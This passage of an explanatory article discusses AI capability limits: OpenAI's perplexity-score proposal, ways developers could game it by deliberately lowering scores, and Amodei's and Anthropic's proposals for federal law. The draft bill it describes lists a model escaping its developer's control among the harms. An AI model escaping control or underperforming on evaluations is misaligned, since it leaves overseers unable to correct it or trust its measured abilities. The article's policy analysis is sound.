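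Microsoft has shown that a developer can compare its model with a rival's if the rival cooperates. OpenAI let Microsoft use the same test data, and the two companies' models already split text in the same way. Microsoft's MAI-2 Base scored 0.819, which Suleyman said was close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. But any developer that holds the test set could train on it, so an independent body might have to keep the text secret and run the test.

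A company that wanted to stay within a limit would have a reason to score worse on the test. If the test used computer code, the company could train on less code of that kind and more of everything else. It could also stop pretraining just short of the limit and use the remaining compute for reinforcement learning, which may make the model more capable while barely affecting its score. In that case, the limit would change how companies build powerful models more than whether they build them.

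Nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach, because some text is unpredictable. Moving from 0.76 to 0.70 would close more than a third of the remaining gap if the minimum were 0.6, but about an eighth if it were 0.3. Pachocki expects small improvements to matter more as models approach the minimum, so equally spaced limits would allow larger and larger jumps in ability.

OpenAI has not proposed a first limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, adds that the essay does not specify the safety milestone, how to measure it, or who would verify it. Until companies agree on these points, the proposal commits none of them to anything. OpenAI did give something up by publishing its scores, which show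 competitors where it stands.

### Proposals for federal law

A few hours before OpenAI's statement of 30 November, Amodei proposed that the US government enforce limits directly. According to Mynavi News, one of his five principles for legislation would let the authorities block the training or deployment of a model that reaches a certain capability level without meeting that level's safety and security standards. This resembles the promise Anthropic dropped in February, but it would apply to every leading developer. Anthropic had argued that one company could not keep such a promise alone, so a law is the obvious remedy.

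His other principles would help to enforce this one. Companies would have to assess a model's risks when training starts, when their staff start to use it, and before release. Government agencies or approved outsiders would test models, and independent evaluators would work inside companies with nearly the same access as employees. The remaining principle is his legal waiting period between generations of models.

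Most of the difficulty lies in deciding which capabilities would require which safeguards, and Amodei does not say. Mowshowitz supports the principles but doubts they would have much force as described. He thinks a company that wanted to evade a required risk report could probably write one that met the formal requirements. He cites Anthropic's separate framework for SB 53 as a sign that even a willing company may do this. He also says the evaluators now working inside AI companies have not received the full access they were promised, partly because companies want to protect trade secrets.

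Anthropic had already circulated a more detailed and more cautious bill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, citing Politico, reported in October that under the bill the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. Independent evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk, and the companies they evaluate could pay them.

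The bill's harm figures match California's definition of a catastrophe and are far lower than the thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The word "imminent" is the demanding part of the test. Suppose a model adds a 1% chance each year of an attack that kills 10,000 people. That is 100 expected deaths a year, twice the bill's figure of 50, but a judge might reasonably rule that an event with a 1% chance is not imminent. The reported text specifies how severe the harm must be but not how likely, so the court would have to decide what probability is enough.

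The bill and Amodei's later principle would also put the burden of proof in different places. The bill would require the government to show that a disaster was close, while the principle would let the government act because a capable model lacked the required safeguards, even if nobody could say how likely a disaster was. Because evidence about dangerous capabilities is often ambiguous, the principle would probably stop more models, including some harmless ones.

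The draft bill would override some state rules, including some of California's, whereas by late November Amodei was arguing that a federal law should mostly set a minimum and leave states free to go further. He also wanted companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they comply with the regulations.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading developers had done. He still considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives that summer, which would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would go much further and ban AI too powerful for people to control.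 Congress had not passed any AI law when Anthropic's draft became public.

### Who would write the limits

Anthropic would have to obey the bill it drafted, as The News International points out, and OpenAI would have to comply with the perplexity limit it suggested. Each company benefits from a rule that it can meet more easily than its rivals. OpenAI has tracked perplexity for years, and Anthropic has more experience writing risk reports than most companies. The proposals may still be good, and developers know more than anyone else about how their models work. The policy analyst Dean Ball argues that SB 53 is better for not prescribing standards, because the technology changes too fast for legislators to define the best ones.

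Gallagher accepts that legislators probably should not write the technical rules, but she does not think companies should either. She suggests copying financial accounting, where a non-profit board of experts writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees the board. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a similar system for AI, in which the government decides what the rules must achieve and licenses private bodies to work out the methods.

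AI does not yet have an equivalent of an accounting standards board. Such a board would set thresholds instead of the companies that have to obey them, and it could update them faster than a legislature can. But accountants had centuries of practice at counting money before anyone standardised how to do it. An AI board would have less to work from, since Anterola and colleagues could not find enough evidence to set even a provisional numerical threshold for biological weapons.
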